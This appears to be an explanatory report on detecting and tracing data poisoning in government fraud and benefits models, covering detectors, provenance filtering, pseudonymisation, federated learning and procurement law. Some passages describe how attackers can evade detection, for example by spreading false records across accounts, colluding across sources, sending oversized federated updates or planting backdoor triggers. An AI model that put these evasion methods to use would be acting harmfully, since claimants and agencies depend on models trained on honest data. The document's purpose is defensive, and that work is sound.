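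Comparing one employee with others can reveal less obvious patterns. Suppose 70 percent of applicants pass a driving test, but one examiner passes 58 out of 60. If that examiner's applicants were typical, the chance of 58 or more passing would be less than one in five million. This doesn't prove bribery, because the examiner may be testing experienced drivers who already hold a similar licence, but the agency could retest some of the applicants. In Massachusetts the comparison would have had to include other units, because several examiners under the same sergeant were giving false scores.

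The threshold also has to allow for the number of employees. If an agency investigates anyone whose pattern would occur by chance one time in 1,000, and it has 5,000 honest clerks, it will investigate about five of them.

A patient insider can stay below any reasonable threshold. Lopez falsified more than 1,000 cases in about five years, or roughly four a week. If he made 200 entries a week, about 2 percent of them were false. The false entries' timing would look normal in the log, and entering case outcomes was his job.

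### What the other rows can reveal

Statistical detectors search the training table or a model trained on it, so they can run even when the agency has no log. Researchers designed many of them for images. For example, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes EPIC, a method that drops suspicious examples during training, and reports tests on standard image collections. A method that works on photographs may do worse on a benefits table, whose columns can hold district codes or reasons for needing money.

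The simplest method is outlier detection, which scores each row by how far it is from the others and flags the highest scores. Some detectors also consider unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a 19-year-old with a retirement pension. These methods need no trusted data and can catch extreme values. They miss false records that look ordinary, so they would probably miss a living pensioner falsely listed as dead.

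The guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious data before training. This is risky for a government because honest people with unusual lives also produce outliers. A similar difficulty affects training methods that try to make models more accurate for small groups by giving more weight to examples that are hard for the model. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that these methods have trouble distinguishing legitimate examples from poison, so they can strengthen an attack. As with a rejected source, someone should investigate an outlier before deleting it.

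A nearest-neighbour label check looks for rows whose label differs from those of similar rows. In the six-row table of benefit advances, request B was for £800, from someone who had been at their address for three weeks. If a clerk relabels B as genuine, the check flags it because two of its three nearest neighbours, A and C, are still labelled fraudulent. But the check also wrongly flags A and C, because each now has two neighbours labelled genuine, B and D. D is not very similar to either, but it counts as a near neighbour because the table has so few frauds. A table with hundreds of similar frauds would mostly avoid this problem.

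A nearest-neighbour check can also miss false rows that resemble one another. If an attacker inserts five copies of the same request with the same false label, each copy's three nearest neighbours are other copies, so their labels match. The software would have to look at nine neighbours or more before genuine rows could outnumber the other four copies. An exact-duplicate search would find the copies sooner.

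Influence estimates measure how much each row affects a particular prediction. Removing a row and retraining would give the answer directly, but that is too slow for a million rows. For a model such as logistic regression, a formula approximates how the model's error on case z would change if row i were removed:

change in error ≈ (1/n) × g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i)

Here n is the number of rows, g(i) is the pull that row i exerts on the model's weights, and H is a matrix describing how firmly the whole table holds the weights in place. A negative result means the model would do better on case z without row i. In logistic regression, g(i) is (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, as in the earlier training equation. If the model gives a request a 90 percent chance of fraud and a clerk has labelled it genuine, pᵢ − yᵢ is 0.9. For a similar request with a 10 percent chance and the same label, it is 0.1, so the first row pulls about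 nine times as hard.

This method suits targeted poisoning because an investigator can start with one suspicious decision and rank the rows by how much they contributed to it. But somebody has to suspect the decision first, or have a set of cases with trustworthy labels. The formula also doesn't work directly for decision trees, whose predictions change in jumps.

### What happens inside a neural network

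Two other detectors look for backdoors in a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes from each row before making a prediction. A row with a trigger may get the same label as clean rows for a different reason, so its activations may differ from theirs.

To find spectral signatures, the software takes all the rows with one label, looks for the direction in which their activations vary most, and flags the rows furthest from the average in that direction. If a share ε of the rows contain a trigger that shifts their activations by d standard deviations, the variance in that direction rises by ε(1 − ε)d². When 1 percent of rows are poisoned and the shift is five standard deviations, the variance rises by about 25 percent, which is easy to see. With the same shift but only 250 poisoned rows out of 10 million, it rises by about 0.06 percent, and ordinary differences between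 claimants will probably hide it.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the same activations in another way. For each label, the method divides the rows into two clusters, grouping rows with similar activations. If all the rows labelled "genuine" have that label for much the same reasons, both clusters should be fairly large. A small, separate cluster may consist of rows with a trigger, but it may also be an honest minority, such as claimants who live on boats. The method can work without trusted data, but a single false row won't form a cluster. It doesn't work on logistic regression or tree-based models such as XGBoost, because they have no hidden activations.

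The evidence from tabular data is discouraging. In 2025 Tajalli, Koffas and Picek tested several defences against their CatBack attack, which kept every value within its normal range. Spectral signatures and common outlier detectors failed to stop it. This was only one attack, designed to be inconspicuous, but a real attacker would also try to avoid notice. Attackers who know which detector an agency uses can often evade it. The survey by Cinà and colleagues lists the types of attack against which each defence has been tested, and an agency should check this before relying on a defence's published success rate.

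### Why most flagged records are honest

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoned records are rare. Suppose 250 of a table's 10 million records are poisoned, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean records. It will flag about 240 poisoned records and 100,000 clean ones, so about one flag in 420 is correct. One employee spending five minutes on each flag would need about four and a half years to check them all.

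The detector is still useful because a flagged record is about 95 times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one poisoned record, staff would have to check about 120,000 random records but only about 1,260 flagged ones. This assumes they can recognise a poisoned record, for instance by comparing it with the original paperwork. If the lineage lists who entered a poisoned record they find, they can then examine everything else from the same account.

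Counting the flags for each source or editor can narrow the search further. Suppose the records come from 20 agencies of equal size, 5,000 employees entered 2,000 records each, and one of those employees entered all 250 poisoned records.

| Records grouped by | Records in each group | Flags in a typical honest group | Flags in the group with the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| agency | 500,000 | 5,000, give or take 70 | 5,235 |
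| employee | 2,000 | 20, give or take 4 | 255 |

The agency's total is a little high, but real agencies differ by more than that for harmless reasons. The employee has nearly 13 times as many flags as a typical colleague and would top any list of employees ranked by flags. Staff could then check 255 flagged records, most of them poisoned, instead of 100,000.

An attacker could spread the false records over more accounts. With ten accounts and 25 poisoned records in each, each account would have an average of 43 or 44 flags. If the agency investigated every employee with at least 40 flags, it would find about eight of the ten, and chance would probably add no more than one honest employee. If the attacker used 250 accounts and entered one false record from each, the counts would not help identify them. But stealing 250 accounts or bribing their users is much harder than compromising one account.

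These figures hold only if false alarms are spread evenly across employees. An employee who handles only refugees' claims, for example, may have 60 flags out of 2,000 because the detector scores those claims as unusual. The agency should compare employees who do similar work, and treat a high count as a reason to look at the files rather than as evidence of guilt.

### Training with and without each source

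Provenance can also help when no detector can recognise individual false rows. In 2017 Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed testing all the records from one source together. Earlier methods had tested rows individually, but a single row may barely change a model. Their first version needs a small set of trusted records that no attacker could have changed:

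1. Divide the untrusted records by source, such as the office or account that supplied them.
2. Train one model on all of them and another without the first source.
3. Test both models on the trusted records. If the second is more accurate, discard the first source.
4. Repeat with each remaining source.

With 20 offices, this takes about 20 rounds of training, whereas testing each row of DWP's yearly advances separately would take 1.4 million.

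The second version of the method needs no trusted records. It randomly splits each source's records between a training half and a test half. When the software leaves a source out of training, it also leaves it out of the test, so that an attacker's false labels cannot influence the result.

In a small simulation, Baracaldo and colleagues generated 200 honest points, usually labeled 1 if a number x was above 0 and 0 if it was below. They added 30 false points from one source, all with positive values of x and the label 0. A model trained on both kinds of points put the boundary between the labels at 2.84. Removing the false points from the training data moved the boundary to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82 to 78 percent, because the test half still contained false points, and the better model was marked wrong when it didn't reproduce their labels.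 Removing those points too raised accuracy to 93 percent.

The main experiments used the first version with simulated sensors that sent data to a model. In one, two dishonest devices supplied 200 false points to a training set of 1,000. The filter needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence. With 280 trusted points, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on honest data. In a test with handwritten digits, 90 trusted images were enough for a large improvement.

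The results were less consistent when the researchers varied how much data each device sent. This table compares their filter with an earlier one that tests points individually. An accuracy of 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Points per device | Corrupt devices | No defence | Filter by source | Filter by point | Honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68% | 80% | 73% | 87% |
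| 10 | 40% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 85% |
| 50 | 10% | 86% | 83% | 89% | 93% |
| 50 | 40% | 50% | 74% | 50% | 93% |
| 50 | 70% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 91% |
| 70 | 10% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 93% |

Grouping by source helped most when the attack was severe. In the third row, the model was slightly less accurate with the filter than with no defence, probably because the filter discards a source whenever removing it improves accuracy, however slightly. With 120 trusted records, getting one more right raises accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so a single chance result could lead the filter to discard all of an honest office's data. An agency could require a larger improvement, or repeat the test with different trusted records, before discarding a source.

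Every corrupt device in these experiments sent only false points. A government office with one bribed clerk would send mostly true records, so removing all of the office's records would discard far more good data than bad. Grouping records by employee would be more precise, but each group would affect the model less and be harder to judge. Baracaldo and colleagues noticed a related problem with group size and suggested trying several provenance features together, such as device and software version.

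The filter also detects only attacks that lower overall accuracy. A false copy of one person's claim, or a backdoor that nobody has triggered, barely changes accuracy, so the filter is unlikely to remove its source. An agency worried about insiders could add a second test that compares the two models' decisions on its own employees' applications for benefits. If one employee's application is approved only when the model is trained on records from that employee's office, someone should read the file.

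Sources that work together can defeat the filter too. Suppose a table has 100 honest claims from people who recently moved house, and two corrupt offices each add 150 similar but false claims labelled fraudulent. If the software removes either office's records, the other office's false claims still outnumber the honest ones. The model doesn't improve, so the software keeps both sets of records. Baracaldo and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a variant that might avoid this. The software would start with a model trained only on trusted records and add one source at a time. If the trusted set included 50 recent movers, adding either office's records would make the model worse, which would expose that office.

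Later researchers developed other ways to judge whole sources. Konstantinov and colleagues' discrepancy filter compares sources directly with one another and needs no trusted records. *UTrace* (2024) is about tracing an attack to its source after a model has failed.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary change

An agency that monitors its records will often notice a change without knowing the cause. It may be drift, which is ordinary change in data over time, such as when the population ages or people start claiming for new reasons. The NSA and its partners advise that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while "abrupt and dramatic" ones are more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

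This rule may be reasonable for a computer network, but it works poorly for administrative records, which can change suddenly without being poisoned. A new law can change every payment overnight. The guidance's own examples of drift include a supplier switching a column from miles to kilometres, which would multiply every value by about 1.6 at once. SSA's clean-up in 2026 changed tens of millions of records, and the agency announced it publicly.

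Attackers can also work slowly. Someone who needed 250 false records could enter one a week and finish in less than five years. A monitor that compares each month with the last would probably never detect them.

Suppose an office handles 500 requests a month and labels 90 percent of them genuine. A corrupt employee raises that share by a quarter of a percentage point each month for two years. Chance moves the monthly figure by more than one point, so no month looks strange next to the one before. But the average for the second year is about three points higher than for the first, roughly six times what chance would explain. Agencies should therefore compare new records with a fixed earlier period as well as with the previous month. They still can't tell an attack from drift this way, because the office may be receiving more genuine requests.

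An agency can look for poisoned records by checking where a change occurs. If a law has changed, the effect should appear on the same date in every office that applies it, and the agency can look up that date. A bribed clerk's changes appear under one account, while similar clerks' records stay the same. The agency could keep a calendar of new laws, software releases and bulk corrections, and investigate any change that doesn't match an entry.

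A database administrator could still alter records across every office on the night a new law takes effect. To check for this, the agency can calculate how the law should have changed each record. If a benefit rises by 4 percent, a payment of £400 should become £416, and an employee should look at any row where the old and new amounts don't fit the formula. For bulk changes without a formula, such as the deaths that DHS asked SSA to enter, someone still needs to check a random sample.

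## How can records be traced when people must not be identifiable?

When an agency suspects a problem with a row in a training table, an investigator needs a link from the row to the original record to find out who entered it. Privacy rules often require the agency to cut that link. One exception in the Privacy Act lets a federal agency release records for statistical research without the person's consent, but only in a form that identifies nobody. If the agency deletes the names and Social Security numbers, and a researcher then notices a row with wages for two years after the person's date of death, neither the researcher nor the agency can tell whose row it is.

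A lineage log is sensitive too. If it shows that an immigration office copied someone's record in March and a child-protection team copied it in May, a reader learns a lot about that person without seeing the record. An agency that keeps a full history of its data therefore has to protect that history as well as the records.

### Pseudonyms with a key

The usual compromise is to replace each identifier with a pseudonym. A Social Security number (SSN) would be easy to guess from a plain hash, so a keyed pseudonym mixes in a secret number, the key, before hashing. The same SSN always gives the same pseudonym under one key, which lets a model builder join one person's records. Using a different key for each project stops two research teams from using the pseudonyms to join their tables.

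Whoever holds the key, normally the agency, can still trace a poisoned record. The researcher reports the pseudonym, and the agency calculates the pseudonym of every SSN on file until one matches.

A pseudonym can lead an investigator to a person, but the investigator also needs the right version of that person's record. Maria's record had three versions, and only the second listed her as dead. The agency can give every row a random number and keep a private list matching each number to a record version. Joining datasets requires a pseudonym for each person, but tracing a record needs only the row number, which reveals nothing by itself and can differ in every extract. An agency that has to remove the pseudonyms may therefore still be able to keep the row numbers. European data protection law would treat the agency's own copy of the data as personal data for as long as the agency keeps the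 list.

### How Wales splits a record

The SAIL Databank at Swansea University holds de-identified health and other administrative records about people in Wales. Its founders, Ford, Jones and colleagues, described the design in *The SAIL Databank* (2009). It relies on a trusted third party, an organisation that links records for others without seeing what is in them. For a hospital's records, the process works roughly like this:

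1. The hospital splits its file in two and gives each row the same number in both halves.
2. It sends the names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers to the third party, now an NHS body called Digital Health and Care Wales. It sends the diagnoses and treatments to SAIL.
3. The NHS body works out who each person is, replaces their details with a pseudonym, and sends SAIL the pseudonyms and row numbers.
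4. SAIL joins the halves by row number and encrypts the pseudonym again with a key of its own.

The NHS body has the names and SAIL has the diagnoses, but neither has both. A false diagnosis should still be traceable if SAIL and the hospital have both kept the row numbers. SAIL would give the hospital the row number, and the hospital would look up the patient and the employee who made the entry, without telling SAIL the patient's name.

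A linkage mistake is harder to trace. If the NHS body had attached Mario's record to Maria, the hospital's file would look correct and SAIL would have no names to compare, so only the NHS body could find the error. SAIL gives researchers a code for how each link was made, such as an exact or approximate match, so they can at least leave out the weaker links.

Researchers log in remotely to a secure research environment to analyse SAIL's rows, and staff check their results before releasing them. Because the rows stay in one place, staff can look up which projects used an incorrect row. But a researcher who doubts a row can't contact the patient or ask for the paper file, and has to go through SAIL. The environment also has to keep each project's table after the project closes, because if a model leaves the environment and the table is deleted, a later investigator will have nothing to trace.

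### A key that takes several people to open

These measures do little if the suspect works for the agency that holds the key. The agency could instead split the key among people from different organisations, so that several of them must cooperate to recover it. In one method, called secret sharing, software sets the key as the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis and gives each of five holders a different point on the curve. Any three holders can combine their points to work out the parabola and recover the key, but two corrupt holders would learn nothing about it, because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points.

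An investigator would submit the pseudonyms of the suspicious rows with a reason for each. If three holders of key shares agreed, a secure device would rebuild the key, translate only those pseudonyms, and log the request. The investigator would not receive the key, because it would expose everyone in the table. The investigator could then trace the poisoned record, but the researchers could not, nor could the agency acting alone.

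In the United States, an inspector general would be a natural holder. Inspectors general can already match data across agencies to find fraud without the formal agreement that other officials need, according to the Treasury Department's *CMPPA Annual Report 2025*.

### What US law requires when agencies match records

Most officials need an agreement to match records. The Privacy Act's rules on "matching programs" cover computerised comparisons of records to check who is eligible for federal benefits or to recover payments. The two agencies must sign an agreement that specifies each data element they will match, how they will verify the results, and any findings about the accuracy of the records. A board of senior officials must approve the agreement. It lasts at most 18 months, and the board can renew it for one more year.

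The agreement must also provide for the timely destruction of identifiable records created in the match. This protects privacy but may remove evidence that an investigator would want three years later. Keeping row numbers and hashes after the records are destroyed would preserve some of that evidence.

Before an agency stops, cuts or refuses someone's benefit because of a match, it must independently verify the information, send the person its findings with an explanation of how to contest them, and wait for the reply period to end. The U.S. Code defines independent verification as investigating and confirming the specific facts about that person. The reply period is 30 days if the programme has no period of its own. An agency's board can waive verification for basic facts, such as the amount of another benefit, if it is highly confident that they are accurate. Agencies can act sooner to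 protect public health or safety.

These rules protect a pensioner whom somebody has falsely recorded as dead, but not against a false record that helps its subject, because they require verification only before an adverse action and paying a claim is not one. A bribed clerk could therefore clear a fraudster without triggering the check. The Act also covers only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so many of the 6,000 immigrants whom SSA listed as dead may have had no rights under it.

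It is unclear how far the rules apply to model training. They exclude matches for research or statistics if the data can't be used for decisions about particular people. An agency could argue that this exclusion covers a training table because the table isn't used to decide anyone's claim, but a claimant could reply that the model trained on it is.

Another part of the Act in effect requires each agency to keep a basic lineage log. The agency must record the date, purpose and recipient of most disclosures outside the agency, and keep each entry for at least five years. If it later corrects a record at the request of the person it describes, it must tell the recipients listed in the log. The wording doesn't clearly extend this duty to errors the agency finds itself, though poisoned records would often be found that way.

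### Sharing from the Numident

Treasury has since relaxed the rules for Do Not Pay. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) removes the need for a matching agreement until 10 September 2029, but agencies must still sign a simpler data-sharing agreement. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay*, a memo by the White House budget director, Vought (2025), lists that agreement's minimum contents. They include the data elements, security and verification, but not what is known about the records' accuracy, which was the most useful part of a matching agreement for anyone worried about false records. Independent verification and the right to contest a finding still apply.

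Treasury relied on those safeguards when it added the Numident to Do Not Pay in April. When two members of the public raised concerns about errors in SSA's data, Treasury replied in the Federal Register (2026) that agencies would have to judge each payment themselves and, where the law requires it, verify a person's eligibility before acting against them. That answer is reasonable for payments, but it does not correct errors in the Numident or in any table that a model builder has copied from it.

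The Social Security Administration's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (November 2025) adds two "routine uses" (purposes for which an agency may disclose records without consent). One allows disclosures to Treasury for Do Not Pay. The other lets SSA give DHS information about the citizenship or immigration status of "any individual". The earlier version, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records; Correction* (February 2025), allowed narrower disclosures to DHS, such as confirming whether a new employee was a citizen.

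EPIC objected that SSA had given DHS the data before publishing adequate notice. The timing partly supports this, since EPIC and others were already suing over the expanded SAVE system in September 2025. A district court ruled for them in June 2026, and an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. The Supreme Court then allowed the government to use the system, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

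The D.C. Circuit's order in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains how a query works. A state sends DHS a list of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers (SSNs), which DHS passes to the Social Security Administration (SSA). For each person, SSA returns whether the SSN, name and birth date match its records, and whether it lists the person as a citizen, as foreign-born or as dead. If the state sent only part of an SSN and SSA found a match, DHS also receives the full number for its own records.

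The fields the court lists do not show where or when SSA got its answer. A "yes" for "deceased" would look the same whether it came from a doctor's certificate or from DHS's own list of 6,000 names. Adding an entry date and a code for the source would let the recipient trace a false answer while revealing little more about the person.

SSA's notice allows it to tell a state that a death report was wrong and to send corrections to recipients of false entries in the Death Master File.

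### Training without moving the records

Federated learning lets agencies train a shared model without sharing their records. A central office sends the current model to, for example, 20 agencies. Each agency trains it on its own records and sends back only an update, meaning the changes to the model's weights. The office averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round.

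When 20 agencies train a shared model through federated learning, they avoid making 20 new copies of sensitive data, but the centre can no longer search the rows for duplicates or compare them with another register. A corrupt agency can also send a false update. Suppose one weight is 2 and the corrupt agency wants it to be 5. If the other 19 agencies send changes close to zero, it can send a change of 60, and the average change will be about 3. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used this method in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). An attacker who took part in a single round could make the shared model perform a backdoor task with 100 percent accuracy.

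Capping the size of each update at 1 would limit the same attacker to moving the weight by 0.05 a round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that simple defences like this make federated learning highly robust in practice. But that argument concerns systems such as phone networks, where an attacker controls a tiny share of the participants, whereas one corrupt agency out of 20 is 5 percent of them.

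Updates can also leak information about the records used to produce them, so some systems hide each agency's update from the centre. Each pair of agencies agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. These numbers cancel out in the total, so the centre learns the average but not the individual updates. It then can't tell which agency sent the 60, unless the system also makes agencies prove that their hidden updates are within the cap.

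*UTrace*, from 2024, is a partial solution. It deals with a related setting, in which several servers jointly train a model on data that none of them can read. After the model makes a suspicious prediction, the software scores each data owner by how closely the training effect of its records resembles that of the bad prediction. It worked against ten kinds of attack on image, text and malware data, none of which were administrative records. The method points to an owner, who still has to find the false row. If the owner is the attacker, someone else will need the power to inspect its records.

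### Limiting the effect of each record

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training data. In the usual method for neural networks, the software limits how far each record can pull the weights and then adds random noise. This also limits what a poisoned record can do, as Ma, Zhu and Hsu pointed out in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). If an attacker changes k records, then for any outcome

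P(outcome after the attack) ≤ exp(kε) × P(outcome without it)

where ε, the privacy parameter, is smaller when the privacy is stronger. With ε = 0.1, one false record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1.11. Ten records can multiply it by 2.7, and a hundred by about 22,000.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that training on honest records would produce a model that approves a certain fraudulent claim. Under the guarantee, one false copy of the claim could raise that chance to about 1.1 percent at most. In Alparslan's experiment, by contrast, one copy flipped nearly every target in a random forest. The limit rises to 2.7 percent with ten copies, and with 50 there is practically no limit. Because the guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the table, it doesn't protect against a clerk who can falsify a few hundred cases, even among millions of honest ones.

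The noise also makes the model less accurate. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) measures the drop in accuracy on handwritten digits, using a slightly weaker form of the guarantee.

| ε | Accuracy | Limit on the effect of ten poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| no privacy | 98.3% | none |
| 8 | 97% | practically none |
| 2 | 95% | a factor of about 490 million |
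| 0.5 | 90% | a factor of about 150 |

Even at the strongest setting, where the error rate was about six times as high as without differential privacy, ten records could in theory have a large effect. Later methods lose less accuracy, and a bigger table needs less noise for the same ε. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that accuracy dropped most for groups with few examples. A benefits agency should therefore measure the loss of accuracy separately for its smaller groups of claimants before choosing ε.

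## What can a government buyer require of its suppliers?

Agencies often hire a company to clean their records, label them and train the model. Unless a law or the contract sets these requirements, the company decides whether to record the data's lineage, sign its deliveries or limit who can edit the data.

A law binds whoever it names. A government policy, such as a memo from the White House budget office, binds agencies, and it binds a supplier only when an agency writes it into a contract. Guidance from security agencies is not binding on its own, but a buyer can make it binding on a supplier by including it in the contract.

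### Eight terms for a contract

Suppose a benefits agency hires a company to combine the records of 20 offices, label past claims as fraudulent or genuine, and train a fraud model. These terms would give the agency most of what it needs to trace a poisoned record. The deadlines are only examples.

| Term | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Lineage file | with every delivery, a file in a named format that traces each row to a source and a record version |
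| Signed deliveries | a named employee signs the hash of each table, lineage file and model |
| Subcontractors and labellers | a current list of every company, platform and team that can change records or labels |
| Notice of changes | 14 days' warning of a new subcontractor, labelling rule or version of the training code |
| Audit rights | the agency or its auditor may inspect the data and logs and repeat the training |
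| Reports of tampering | within 72 hours of suspecting it |
| Retraining | a new model without the affected records, at a price agreed in advance |
| Return of logs | all lineage, access and training logs within 30 days of the contract's end |

The contract should name a format for provenance records, because a supplier could satisfy a vaguer term, such as "documentation of data sources", with a two-page description. If the contract names PROV or OpenLineage, the agency's software can read the records and reject the delivery when a row has no source.

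The list of subcontractors has to include hosting companies and shared platforms, since one contractor may serve many of the offices. The company can identify labellers by code instead of by name. If it stores the labeller's code with every label, the agency can compare how often each labeller marks claims as genuine and, if one label turns out to be false, find the rest of that labeller's work.

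The deadline for reporting tampering should run from the first suspicion. If it ran from confirmation, the supplier could investigate for months before telling anyone. DWP pays about 1.4 million advances a year, or 3,800 a day, so a model handling that volume would help decide at least 11,500 requests in 72 hours and 57,000 in 15 days.

### United States

American law already covers tampering in general terms. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, the head of each agency must protect the agency's information against unauthorised modification, including information that a contractor holds. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as part of the defence authorisation act for 2023, required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to find a way to ensure that AI contracts address, among other things, securing training data against "unauthorized alteration".

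OMB's current policy on buying AI hardly addresses the provenance of training data. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the memo known as M-25-22, lists seven subjects for AI contracts: intellectual property and use of government data, privacy, the cost of switching suppliers, risk management, testing, performance, and notice of new features. None of them concerns the history of training data or what a supplier must do if someone alters the data. The memo applies to contracts that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025 onwards, and to older contracts when agencies renew them.

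Its strongest requirement is on testing. Contracts "must provide the contracting agency the ability to regularly monitor and evaluate" the system. The agency must use test data that it defines itself and that the supplier should not be able to see, so the supplier can't tune a model to pass. The agency could also use these trusted cases to check each source's contribution. To look for backdoors and targeted poisoning, it would also need to include possible triggers and some of its own employees' claims in the test data.

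Other parts of the memo are less strict. Vought encourages agencies to make suppliers return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. Agencies "should consider, where relevant" asking for notice before a supplier adds new features. Information about subcontractors appears only in a footnote, as one example of what an agency could consider when comparing bids.

A companion memo, M-25-21, adds duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on someone, such as losing access to a public service. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its likely impact, and Vought tells agencies to require enough descriptive information from suppliers for that assessment. An agency must stop or pause high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum standards, according to the National Law Review. A supplier could argue that a fraud model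 which only refers claims to an employee is not high-impact, because its output is not the main basis for a decision.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has written a contract clause that binds suppliers. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Industry objected, and in June GSA narrowed the clause to large language models that process government data. The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's usual regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

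The narrowed clause leaves out systems like DWP's, because a classifier that scores rows in a table is not a language model. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause does cover "agentic" systems, so it would apply to many AI agents that amend case files. The main contractor must notify the government within 72 hours of a material violation. It must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that do certain AI work on government data, and prove compliance partly through statements those subcontractors sign.

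The clause gives the contractor seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less truthful, worse at its task or less constrained by its safeguards. The government may test the model and suspend its use at any time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice of a change, access to the new model and a chance to test it.

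These duties deal better with a supplier that replaces one model with another than with an attack on training data. A contractor that watches only those measures would not notice a backdoor. Tampering triggers the 72-hour deadline only if it violates the clause. Will describes no duty to record where training data came from. The clause mainly keeps confidential what officials type into a model and what it produces, and the June draft barred suppliers from training on that data.

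In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering data poisoning among other risks, and to add them to its procurement rules. The requirements bind a supplier only once they are in its contract, and the directive does not cover the civilian agencies that hold most benefit and tax records.

Federal agencies also choose security measures from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. One of its controls, SR-4, is close to the first term in the list above. It requires organisations to "document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" of the systems, components and associated data they select. NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all omit SR-4, so an agency can apply every standard control to a high-impact system without having a provenance control.

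NIST could change this in practice through "overlays", which are ready-made selections of controls for particular uses. In January 2026 it circulated a discussion draft of one for agencies that use or fine-tune predictive AI, which includes fraud models (NIST, 2026). The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), listed no finished overlay as of its 8 January update. An agency can add SR-4 to its own requirements and write it into a contract without waiting for an overlay.

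### European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, which it describes as "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set". Article 10 requires them to manage "data collection processes and the origin of data", as well as labelling and cleaning. The training data must be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

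The provider must also write technical documentation that describes the provenance of the training data and how people labelled it, and must keep this documentation for ten years. The Act doesn't prescribe a format or require a history of each record, so a written description of the 20 offices might be enough. Regulators can demand both the documentation and the training data. A buyer gets instructions for using the system, which include information about the training data only where appropriate. It has to ask for anything more in the contract.

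Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to a regulator, usually within 15 days. If a system breaks the rules, the provider must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. Retraining would be one way to fix a poisoned model, but the Act doesn't specify who pays for it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act to move their start date for benefit systems and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities are already using by then generally have until August 2030. A city that buys a benefits model in December 2026 can therefore get the protections of Articles 10 and 15 only by writing them into its contract.

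A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has written model contract clauses for buying AI systems. The 2025 version has a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full set makes the EU AI Act's duties on data, record-keeping and security contractual obligations to the buyer. It also gives the buyer rights to audit the supplier and obtain datasets, which are two of the Act's largest omissions from a buyer's point of view. The clauses are optional, and they don't specify a lineage format or require signed deliveries. A buyer attaches them to an ordinary contract, which still has to set the price and duration.

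### Britain, Canada and the eight-nation guidance

Under Britain's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, developers should document the sources of their training data and publish hashes of the model components they release. The standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but a buyer can make it binding by citing its number in a contract instead of drafting dozens of technical terms.

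The code emphasises training data from public sources, because somebody may have poisoned it. Under the code, developers should record where and when they got such data. A benefits register is not public, but a clerk may have been selling changes to it. In that case, a developer who keeps a careful history of a web page but not of the register has documented the less risky source.

Canada instead puts duties on the department that uses a system. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is binding policy for most federal departments, requires them to make sure that the data a system uses is "traceable". A department that uses proprietary software must also keep the right to access and test it, for instance during an investigation or audit, so it can't comply by buying a product that nobody may inspect. The directive doesn't specify how to trace the data, set a deadline for reporting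 tampering or require signatures.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026) has the most practical questions for a supplier, including "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued the guidance on 6 March 2026 with its counterparts in seven other countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia. It advises buyers to require a bill of materials for each AI system, identify subcontractors and put security requirements in contracts. Suppliers and their own suppliers should report incidents "upon discovery".

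NCSC-NZ and its partners describe lineage tracking as still under development, though OpenLineage can already record much of a dataset's lineage. They also suggest training separate models on different datasets and investigating any that behave differently. Their advice complements the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, which covers cryptography in more detail.

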